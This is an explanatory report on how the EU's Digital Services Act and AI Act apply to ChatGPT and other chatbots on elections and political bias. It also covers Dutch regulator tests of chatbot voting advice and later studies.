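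The Commission announced its decision four months later in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with Coimisiún na Meán, because the company that provides it in the EU is based in Ireland. Usage has kept growing. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average for the six months to 30 September 2026 at 185.6 million users, more than four times the threshold.

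The Commission could instead have designated ChatGPT a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued in *Between search and platform* that it was partly a search engine and partly a platform, since users can publish customised versions of ChatGPT for others to use. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* points out that the platform label might have helped OpenAI, because platforms are usually not liable for what their users upload. OpenAI could then have argued that ChatGPT's answers were its users' content.

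That argument would probably have failed. According to recital 18 in the explanatory preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the protection does not cover information that comes from the provider itself. ChatGPT writes its own sentences, even when it takes the facts from someone else's website.

### Whether ordinary chat counts

The designation is based on the 159.1 million people who used ChatGPT's search feature. In many conversations, the model doesn't search and answers from what it learned in training. According to The Next Web, which cites a report by Politico, the DSA should cover ChatGPT's answer when a user asks it to name the candidates in a local election, but may not cover a discussion of whom to vote for.

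The definition favours a narrow reading, since a model that answers from its weights does not search any websites. Under Recital 15, when the DSA covers only some of a company's services, its rules apply only to those services. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) mentions Snapchat as a precedent, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging.

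Lorente and Gardhouse defend a much wider reading. They argue that a model's weights contain compressed information from much of the web, so a model that draws on them meets the same need as a search engine that consults an index. But nobody would call consulting an encyclopedia a search of all websites, even though people use encyclopedias to look things up, as they do ChatGPT. The AI Act also suggests a narrower reading, since a recital that Lorente and Gardhouse quote describes a chatbot acting as a search engine as one that searches websites and then adds the results to its existing knowledge.

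Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a better argument for covering ordinary chat. Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they think the chat function may be such a system. The Commission left this open when it announced that it would gain powers to investigate the designated services and, "where applicable, any related system".

The same model can write answers with or without a search, so OpenAI can hardly assess ChatGPT's search feature without examining the model. If fine-tuning made the model hostile to a political party, that hostility could affect its summaries of search results as well as its other conversations. It seems reasonable to read the Digital Services Act as covering the model to the extent that it shapes search answers. It is harder to justify applying the Act to a long conversation about a user's values that never leads to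 a search.

This boundary would be awkward in practice because ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search, so two voters could ask the same question and receive answers under different rules. A strictly narrow reading would even give OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT search less often for political questions. OpenAI would then be accountable for fewer answers, but more answers would be out of date.

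If OpenAI retrained the model to correct a problem, the model's answers would change everywhere, while a new instruction that applies only when ChatGPT searches would not affect ordinary chat.

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She worries that the strongest duties will not cover risks such as emotional dependency. The Commission had not published the full decision when The Next Web reported on it in early September, and experts said that without it they could not tell exactly what OpenAI had to do.

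### Illegal content and lawful opinion

The DSA creates no new speech crimes. Recital 12 defines illegal content as content that is illegal under EU law or under national law that complies with EU law. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany. Calling for the EU to be dissolved is a lawful opinion, and nothing in the DSA requires ChatGPT to argue against it.

| What ChatGPT writes | Is it lawful? | What the DSA requires |
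|---|---|---|
| A text in German that denies the Holocaust | No, in Germany | Reduce the risk of such texts and handle reports of them |
| A case for dissolving the EU | Yes | No particular position |
| A wrong polling date, given by mistake | Normally yes | Assess and reduce the risk to elections |
| True but one-sided accounts of a party | Yes | Unclear |

OpenAI already has an online form for reporting illegal content. Its liability for illegal ChatGPT output, such as a false accusation against a candidate, depends mainly on national law.

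The last two rows show that OpenAI may have to act on some lawful answers. Article 34 covers negative effects on elections whether or not the content that causes them is illegal, and recital 9 mentions the risks of disinformation separately from illegal content.

### A wrong polling date

Suppose a country votes on Sunday 6 June 2027, but ChatGPT's search gives some people the date as 13 June because it found an article about a possible second round. If a million voters ask and 3 percent get the wrong date, 30,000 people could miss the election.

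OpenAI should have foreseen this error in its risk assessment. The European Commission's 2024 election guidance, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms*, warns that AI systems can invent information and mislead voters. Under Article 34, providers must consider both the likelihood and the severity of a harm. A lost vote is serious because it cannot be restored after polling day. The assessment should also estimate how often the error occurs in each of the country's languages, since ChatGPT may find the electoral authority's website in one language and an old news article in another.

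For the next step, the guidelines recommend several measures that suit this case:

- base election answers on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and quote them accurately
- show users the sources and warn them about possible errors
- test the system on election questions before release, with outside experts
- set targets for factual accuracy and keep monitoring the results

The Commission wants election measures in place at least one to six months before the election period and for at least a month afterwards. Its guidelines are recommendations, so OpenAI can choose other measures if they work. The Commission wrote the guidelines before the 2024 European Parliament elections but meant them to remain useful afterwards, and it may amend or withdraw them. In 2025 it added a toolkit to help national regulators prepare for elections.

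OpenAI could make ChatGPT take polling dates only from the electoral authority and link to its website. If this cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, about 1,000 of the million voters would still get the wrong date. Refusing to answer would avoid those errors, but it would deny the right date to the other 999,000. A refusal that includes the link would inconvenience them much less.

OpenAI could check the new error rate by testing the system on about 3,000 varied questions. A system that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of answering them all correctly (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below 0.1 percent, provided the errors are independent and the questions resemble those voters ask. OpenAI would need to repeat the test in each language.

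The auditor would then examine whether OpenAI had identified the risk and whether its measures worked. But the first audit may not be finished until around January 2028, seven months after the vote. The Commission also recommends that providers review their own performance after each election and publish a version of the results, which could reveal the error sooner. Outside researchers can put the question to ChatGPT themselves before polling day.

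If OpenAI had tested its system and some errors still got through, it would probably have complied, because Article 35 requires only reasonable measures. Its position would be much weaker if it had never considered the risk, which is quite possible, judging by the reports of companies already under the DSA. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Disinformation* criticizes most of these reports for concentrating on intentional misuse and breaches of the companies' own policies. The wrong polling date involves neither, since no user led ChatGPT to make the mistake.

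### A slanted answer about a party

Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT about the Harbour Party, an invented party that wants lower taxes and less immigration. ChatGPT searches the web and replies with six true sentences, five about a funding scandal and one about the party's programme. When another voter asks about the rival Meadow Party, which has had a similar scandal, the reply also has six true sentences, but five are about the party's programme and one is about the scandal.

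OpenAI would first have to decide whether uneven answers are a risk to civic discourse or elections. One uneven answer is not a society-wide risk, but the same pattern in hundreds of thousands of answers could influence a close election. The guidelines offer some support for treating it as a risk, because they mention "biased" AI content alongside false and misleading content. They also ask providers to show that their moderation decisions do not affect "the equality of candidates", but whether this extends to a chatbot's own answers is a matter of interpretation.

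OpenAI could measure the slant fairly easily by asking the same questions about every party in many different wordings and comparing how much of each answer deals with scandals. Deciding what the result should be is much harder. If the Harbour Party's leaders had stolen public money and the Meadow Party had filed a form late, giving both scandals equal space would be unfair to the Meadow Party. The electoral authority can settle a dispute about a polling date, but no authority in the EU is responsible for deciding how much attention a party's scandal deserves, and most Europeans would not want one.

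The slant could also come from ChatGPT's choice of sources, which would make it a question of media pluralism. If the search relied mainly on a newspaper group that disliked the Harbour Party, OpenAI could draw on a wider range of publications without judging the party itself. Readers are unlikely to correct the imbalance themselves. Verfassungsblog cites research finding that chatbot users click through to sources 95.7 percent less often than users of traditional search.

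OpenAI could also use the same outline for every party, covering its programme, record and the main criticisms of it, or stop describing parties and link to their manifestos instead. The DSA does not require any one of these solutions. A company worried about a fine might prefer the links, but voters would then have less help comparing the parties.

The difficulty would become serious if the Commission found OpenAI's measures inadequate. It would have to explain why the answers about the Harbour Party harmed civic discourse, which would be hard to do without some view of what a fair answer looks like. The Commission could more easily avoid that judgment by asking only whether OpenAI had tested for differences between parties, investigated what it found and published the results. OpenAI would still decide what to say about the Harbour Party, but outsiders could judge its reasons.

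### The charge of censorship by pressure

Critics of the DSA think this kind of uncertainty can lead to censorship. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, Washington claims that the EU unfairly targets American companies and infringes freedom of speech. Verfassungsblog reported in February 2026 that the United States had imposed visa bans over European tech regulation, including one on former European commissioner Thierry Breton, and was preparing a trade investigation.

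The argument about speech is that the law could change ChatGPT's answers even if nobody orders OpenAI to change one. The law allows very large fines over risks that it does not define, and the Commission interprets the duty, investigates the company and sets the fine. A company that cannot predict what the Commission will accept may become overcautious, and its users would not know what it had left out.

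The Commission replies that its digital laws apply to all companies, wherever they are based. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, €550 million under the DSA for doing too little to stop sales of illegal products. This is a fair answer to the complaint about American companies, but it barely addresses the complaint about political speech.

No article of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission prescribe a political position. Article 36 allows it to demand action in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, but even then the provider chooses the specific measures. The Commission's guidelines tell companies to consider how their policies affect political expression, parody and satire. They also say that contacts with national authorities should be limited to sharing relevant information, and recommend that both sides report openly on those contacts.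 A company that disagrees with the Commission can go to court, as Amazon and Zalando did over their designations.

But the critics are right that the duties affect lawful speech. The guidelines discuss "legal but harmful" AI content and suggest that platforms greatly reduce the reach of AI-generated misinformation about the electoral process. A provider that suppresses too much lawful speech may also breach the DSA, because free expression is among the rights it must protect. The incentives are still uneven, because a regulator can more easily find evidence that ChatGPT gave a harmful answer than that it withheld a lawful one.

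Pressure can also be informal. In August 2024, just before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton sent Musk a public letter reminding him of the platform's duties under the DSA. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. The letter had no legal force, but a company could reasonably take such a warning from the responsible commissioner seriously.

The charge of censorship is weak for the polling date, since no legitimate opinion is lost when ChatGPT gives the right day. It is stronger for the Harbour Party, where the Commission could punish a company over lawful and accurate sentences. A social network silences a user when it removes their post, whereas OpenAI changes its own text when it alters how ChatGPT describes a party, though that change affects what millions of voters read.

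Verfassungsblog suggests independent oversight because the Commission is both a political body and the enforcer of these rules. This would address critics' fear that the Commission might pressure OpenAI in order to please European governments, and would also guard against the Commission enforcing the rules too leniently to get a better trade deal from Washington.

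## The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and political influence

The DSA applies to ChatGPT as a search service. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also applies to the underlying model, even when other companies build products on it. Developers of the most capable models must look for and reduce society-wide dangers, which can include dangers to democracy. But the Act does not require a model to be politically neutral, and an ordinary political slant probably falls outside its main duties.

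### Which rules apply now

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which include systems meant to influence elections. The regulation did not change the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

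| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, but older systems had until 2 December to add technical marks |
| Rules for systems that aim to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

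The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the Commission can fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The summary may give outsiders a rough idea of which sources shaped a model's political answers. Only providers of models "with systemic risk" must assess risks.

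### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

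The DSA's concept of systemic risk is wider than the AI Act's, since a very large service can create such a risk with quite simple technology. A search engine that gives millions of people the wrong polling date poses a systemic risk under the DSA even if its model is mediocre.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision published by an American non-profit, sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

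- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks

Article 55 imposes a duty of process and leaves the content of a model's answers to the provider. Neither Article 55 nor the definition of systemic risk mentions democracy, but the Act's preamble does. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives negative effects on "democratic processes" as an example of a systemic risk, along with the spread of false or discriminatory content. It also mentions disinformation that threatens democratic values. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty, so a danger to democracy must still meet the definition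 of systemic risk.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (ai-act-law.eu). Engineers usually estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameter count by the number of tokens in its training text and by six. The six is the approximate number of calculations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

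For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24.

That is 63 percent of the EU threshold, so the presumption does not apply. The model has 70 times the one billion parameters that Russia's AI law requires of a large foundation model. Its developer could cross the EU threshold without adding parameters by training it on about 24 trillion tokens.

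Neither threshold measures political influence. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 13b, a much smaller model, more favourable to China's government by training it on a few thousand articles. A model below the EU threshold could become the most popular chatbot in a small country shortly before an election. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the number of users.

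Companies that adapt someone else's model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. Yet Graham and colleagues needed only 200 examples to shift a model's politics noticeably. If a political party fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on 200 answers of 500 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 4.2 × 10^16 calculations, and the threshold is 50 million times higher.

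### Four risks that signatories must assess

The details of how to assess a systemic risk are in a Code of Practice rather than in Article 55. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies may choose to sign it and then use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Every signatory with a model in this class must assess four risks:

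| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping people to make or use such weapons |
| Loss of control | People becoming unable to direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do |

Of the four risks, only harmful manipulation directly concerns politics. It covers the strategic use of persuasion, deception or personalised messages to distort what large numbers of people, or "high-stakes decision-makers", think and do. The Code emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and warns that models capable of such manipulation could undermine democratic processes.

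The definition has several parts, so examples help. The Harbour Party is the invented party from the discussion of the DSA.

| Case | Harmful manipulation? |
|---|---|
| A model gives mildly left-leaning answers to a political questionnaire | Very unlikely, since nobody is trying to influence anyone |
| A chatbot dwells on the Harbour Party's scandal because its sources do | Unlikely, for the same reason |
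| A foreign agency uses a model to send a million voters personal messages from invented neighbours | Yes |
| A developer secretly trains its chatbot to turn users against the Harbour Party over many conversations | Probably |

An ordinary slant falls outside the Code's definition, mainly because it involves no strategy. It is less certain whether the definition covers a developer that manipulates its own users. The Code seems to have been written with outside misuse in mind, but its wording also fits that case.

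A signatory must define measurable tiers for this risk based on what the model can do. For example, a company could decide that a model reaches a certain tier if a ten-minute conversation with it changes how 5 percent of undecided volunteers intend to vote. To test this, the company could have the model argue for the Harbour Party with half the volunteers and for the rival Meadow Party with the other half.

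The test measures how well a model persuades, so the company and the AI Office don't have to agree on what a neutral answer looks like. But it is a poor way to detect political slant. A model that always praised the Harbour Party but persuaded nobody would stay below the tier, and a model that moved both groups by 8 percent would exceed it despite treating the parties equally.

### How other risks to democracy can enter

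Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers repeat the process until every risk they have identified is acceptable.

The provider first lists possible risks. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and freedom of expression, and risks from false content and the concentration of power. The provider then assesses whether each risk is systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

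Suppose a company finds that its new model can write convincing fake local news in every EU language. It might reasonably drop this risk from its list because older, weaker models can do the same. Dropping it would be much harder to justify if the model could also set up a hundred fake newspapers, invent their journalists and run them for months without help. If the company kept the risk on the list, it would have to describe how someone might use this ability, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. If it found the risk unacceptable, it could not release the model until it had reduced the risk, for example through training or a filter.

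A political slant would probably not meet the first of the three conditions, since the least capable models have slants too. The company could still count it as something that makes another risk worse. The Code's list of harmful tendencies, which is not exhaustive, includes producing misinformation and "discriminatory bias" but not political bias. Discriminatory bias may cover a chatbot that gives worse legal advice to users who mention voting for the Harbour Party, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of political opinion. The Charter would not obviously protect the party itself from an unflattering description.

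The Code's reporting rules have a similar gap. They set deadlines for reporting deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, among other harms. Election interference is not on the list, so a provider would have to report it under one of the listed harms.

### What the AI Office learns about a model's politics

Before a signatory releases a model in this class, it must send the AI Office a report. The report must include the system prompt, the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. The AI Office should therefore find out if a company were to instruct its model to avoid questions about the Hungarian government.

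The company must also explain whether and how governments influence its decisions to develop or release models. This requirement applies more clearly to pressure to withhold a model than to pressure to change one of its answers.

Signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential. This limited disclosure is a weakness for political answers, because journalists and rival parties are more likely than AI Office staff to notice that a principle sounds fair but favours one side.

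### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on manipulation.

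Meta refused to sign the Code, and the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed. The current list includes none of the big Chinese developers either. Meta said the Code set Europe "down the wrong path", and xAI called the parts it rejected "overreach".

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and, according to the European Commission, show its compliance by other means. The Code's detailed commitments do not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models have refused to answer questions about China or given slanted answers in several studies. If one of their models has systemic risk and is on the EU market, the AI Office will have to judge an assessment that may be quite different from the one the Code sets out.

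Few companies have these duties. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have them. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones. This limit makes sense for bioweapons, where a weaker model adds little danger. For political influence, it would leave out popular chatbots that are good but not among the most advanced.

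### Manipulative systems, election tools and labels

Other parts of the Act apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, whatever the size of the model inside.

Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. If a chatbot falsely told citizens with foreign-sounding names that the police would be checking papers at polling stations, and some of them stayed at home as a result, the deception and its effect would be clear. A regulator would still have to decide whether losing the chance to vote is a significant harm, and it should surely decide that it is. An openly one-sided argument for the Harbour Party would not be a banned technique,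 however many voters it convinced.

The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote or the result of an election or referendum, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. The high-risk category excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software that plans a campaign's leaflet rounds. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for harmful biases and allow for human oversight.

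Most political conversations with AI fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class because classification depends on the system's purpose. A campaign chatbot built to win over undecided voters belongs in the class, but ChatGPT does not, even if it influences far more votes, because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant. European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), an analysis by a network of pro-democracy organisations, concludes that the Act does not protect elections well enough because it is very difficult to bring any application into the class.

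The postponement weakens the protection further. France will hold its presidential election in spring 2027, months before the high-risk rules apply. The rules will generally not cover a campaign tool that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its developer significantly changes its design.

The labelling rules in Article 50 apply more widely. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, such as a fake recording of a candidate, must disclose that it was made with AI. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

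Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 120* explains that these labels should help very large online services handle risks to democratic processes under the DSA. A social network can more easily find fake recordings of a candidate if they are marked. But a label shows where a text came from, not whether it is slanted, so it gives little help to a ChatGPT user who already knows that a machine wrote the unflattering account of the Harbour Party.

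### When the model is part of a very large service

ChatGPT's search function has been a very large online search engine under the DSA since August 2026, so both the DSA and the AI Act require OpenAI to assess risks to democracy. *Recital 118* of the AI Act is meant to prevent this duplication. If a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to it. Regulators should presume that the provider has also fulfilled the matching duties in the AI Act, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover.

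The DSA explicitly covers elections and civic discourse, so OpenAI's assessment under that law should come first for political answers in ChatGPT's search. The DSA does not cover the risk of people losing control of a model, so OpenAI must assess that risk under the AI Act. OpenAI also sells other businesses access to its models. The presumption does not apply to a bank's chatbot that runs on one of these models, because the chatbot is not part of a designated search engine.

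The 2026 amendments confirmed this order. They made the AI Office the only supervisor under the AI Act for AI systems that are, or belong to, a very large platform or search engine. The preamble calls the DSA's risk assessment, measures and audit the "first point of entry", though the AI Office may still investigate afterwards. Authorities must also take into account earlier fines for the same conduct.

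The same passage of the preamble allows the authorities to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office may therefore have ChatGPT's system prompt and list of refused topics, while the officials who enforce the DSA, who also work for the Commission, cannot rely on them without OpenAI's consent. The restriction prevents documents a company provided for one purpose from being used against it for another, but it makes a slanted answer harder to investigate. The DSA officials can still demand the information directly from OpenAI.

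### Whether the law should require neutrality

The Act leaves political bias largely unregulated. No specific rule would prevent a developer from releasing a model that consistently favours one side, as long as it was not unusually persuasive or deceptive. Ceron and colleagues found that such slants are common and closely follow the training data, so they can arise without malicious intent by the developer. The DSA goes somewhat further. CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute, points out that it requires very large services to consider their effects on media pluralism. But this requirement covers only the few chatbots that the Commission has designated.

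The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let providers of any AI model use sensitive personal data, which in EU law includes political opinions, to detect and correct certain harmful biases where strictly necessary. The new article "does not create any obligation" to do so.

The main reason for restraint is that a regulator imposing a duty of neutrality would have to define neutrality. Suppose five parties contest an election. A chatbot could give each party a fifth of its answer, which helps the small ones, or divide the space by votes in the last election, which helps the party in power. Both methods are fair in some sense. Questions about issues are harder still, since a middle position on abortion in Malta would look very conservative in Sweden. On factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, giving both sides equal space would mislead people.

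It is also dangerous to give this power to officials whose careers depend on elections. The American order on neutral AI shows how easily a government can define neutrality in a way that singles out its opponents' ideas. European law also makes such a rule hard to justify. The preamble to the 2026 amendments describes even the new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent as an interference with freedom of expression. It defends the ban as "closely tailored", and nobody has found a way to tailor a rule on lawful political opinions that closely.

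These objections are strong against prescribing balanced answers, but much weaker against making companies measure and disclose their models' slant. Signatories already have to tell the AI Office which principles their models should follow. The EU could require them to publish those principles, along with their models' results on several political tests designed by independent researchers. Developers would probably train their models to do well on the published tests, as they do with other benchmarks, so the tests would have to differ in method and change regularly. Voters could then see whether a model leans left on taxes or right on immigration, and decide whether they mind.

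## European practice: voting advice, Grok and publicly funded models

EU law does not require chatbots to be politically neutral, but European authorities can influence them through public warnings, investigations and funding. The Dutch data protection authority asked companies to stop people using their chatbots for voting advice. The European Commission opened proceedings over Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. A Latvian company used EU support to train a model on data from which it had removed Russian propaganda.

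### How chatbots matched Dutch voters to parties

Many Dutch voters use online voting aids before an election. In two of these aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, users answer about 30 questions and then see which parties agree with them most. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested whether chatbots could also do this.

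The authority created profiles of fictional voters, each with views typical of one party in parliament. It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from France's Mistral AI, and asked which three parties best fitted each voter. Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, put it at 200 per party. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total, which would be 100 for each of the 15 parties.

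Either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, came first in over 56 percent of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). With one chatbot, the figure was over 80 percent. The table uses the party shares from DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The last column assumes equal numbers of profiles for all 15 parties.

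| Party | Share of first choices | Share with perfect matching |
|---|---|---|
| PVV | 30% | 6.7% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 25% | 6.7% |
| The other 13 parties together | About 44% | 86.7% |

The chatbots ranked D66 and the VVD, two liberal parties with long experience of government, first much less often. They almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB or two smaller parties first, even when a voter's views matched the party's exactly. Yet D66 narrowly finished first at the election, and the CDA won 18 of the 150 seats.

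Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models predict likely text, so the best-known party on a voter's side of politics can seem a safe choice. The models may also fail to distinguish parties with similar views. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the chatbots surprisingly often recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party that gets less media coverage.

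The errors do not look like a political preference, since the two favoured parties are bitter opponents. Chatbots also favoured different parties when asked a different question. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a test in which 47 employees of the broadcaster BNR asked four chatbots to name one party to vote for if they wanted the Netherlands to do well. ChatGPT named D66 about three-quarters of the time, Grok usually named the VVD, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer. A tester who used only one of these methods could easily have misjudged which party ChatGPT favours.

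### A request to refuse

The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on providers to prevent this use. Van der Burgt compared requests for voting advice with requests for help making improvised weapons, which chatbots already refuse.

This request does not favour any party, but it asks companies to withhold a lawful kind of answer, which goes further than asking them to measure and reduce errors. The comparison with weapons is also exaggerated, because a bad voting tip does much less harm and the voter can check it in a few minutes with StemWijzer.

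Refusing to answer also has a drawback. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien about a study in which people could ask a chatbot to explain the terms used in a voting aid. Participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using it and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu still thinks voters should ask chatbots for information about parties, not for recommendations.

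That line is hard to draw in practice. If a voter asks which party wants to freeze rents and build more nuclear power stations, a factual answer may name a single party. A company that blocked every such question would also block much of the information voters legitimately want.

Before the German federal election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched Wahl.Chat, which answers questions about parties from their manifestos. It attributes each claim to the party and tells users when a manifesto does not address a point. Schimpf concedes that a determined user can still push it towards a biased answer. Providers of general chatbots could use the same method instead of refusing to answer, and it would help voters more.

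The authority also argued that AI systems which give voting advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and consistency. The aim is sound, but general assistants such as ChatGPT probably fall outside the high-risk category.

### What later tests found

The authority repeated its test before the Dutch municipal elections of 18 March 2026. It warned that chatbots ignored local parties, according to a headline in NL Times' *voting aid*. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted email company Beeble, reports that the authority tested five chatbots, this time including Claude, and that less than 1 percent of their recommendations named a specific local party.

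Such parties run in a single municipality, where they often win a large share of the vote. Models have little text about most of them to learn from, so this failure probably needs no political explanation. The failure still puts these parties at a disadvantage if many people rely on chatbots.

In the same campaign, local media reported that specialised AI voting aids gave misleading advice in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen and showed parties that did not exist. Much of the coverage concerned keus.nl, a site built on Claude. Its creator took it offline and called it an interesting experiment with too many flaws, according to a briefing note in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). A site made only to help people choose a party fits the AI Act's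 high-risk class better than ChatGPT does.

By November 2026 chatbots seemed more reluctant to recommend a party. A study ahead of Spain's general election found that they avoided doing so, and that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference (Catalan News, *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election*, 2026).

An American test shows that a chatbot can avoid recommendations and still lean slightly to one side. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports on 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the midterm elections. Each user asked the same questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

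The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with ChatGPT's memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The difference seemed to come from what ChatGPT emphasised, as its tone and sources hardly changed. The effect is very small and the analysis is preliminary. A test with invented profiles, like the Dutch one, would not detect it, because invented voters have no earlier conversations with ChatGPT.

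These results suggest that if models refused to name a party, as the Dutch authority wanted, the less visible problem of what they emphasize would remain. The results do not show that companies followed the Dutch request, because the American researchers asked for advice in a different way, about a two-party system, and companies have their own reasons to avoid taking sides.

### What the Dutch government can do

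After the reports about keus.nl, Mirjam Bikker, a member of parliament, asked the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, who could act against such tools. He replied that no Dutch body had the power to do so. In *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), he explained that the government must remain neutral in election debates and had therefore never taken a role in voting aids or tried to influence them. He was now examining whether it should help ensure they are reliable, understandable and transparent.

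Heerma added that model providers are responsible for preventing bias and that the EU's AI Office already supervises this. That probably overstates the office's role, because ordinary political slant seems to fall outside the AI Act's main duties.

The ministry has responded mainly by talking with companies. Heerma (2026) told parliament in *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* that officials had met Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss the companies' responsibility for protecting public debate and elections. Such private talks can put pressure on a company without leaving a public record, and this concern underlies the charge that the EU censors by pressure.

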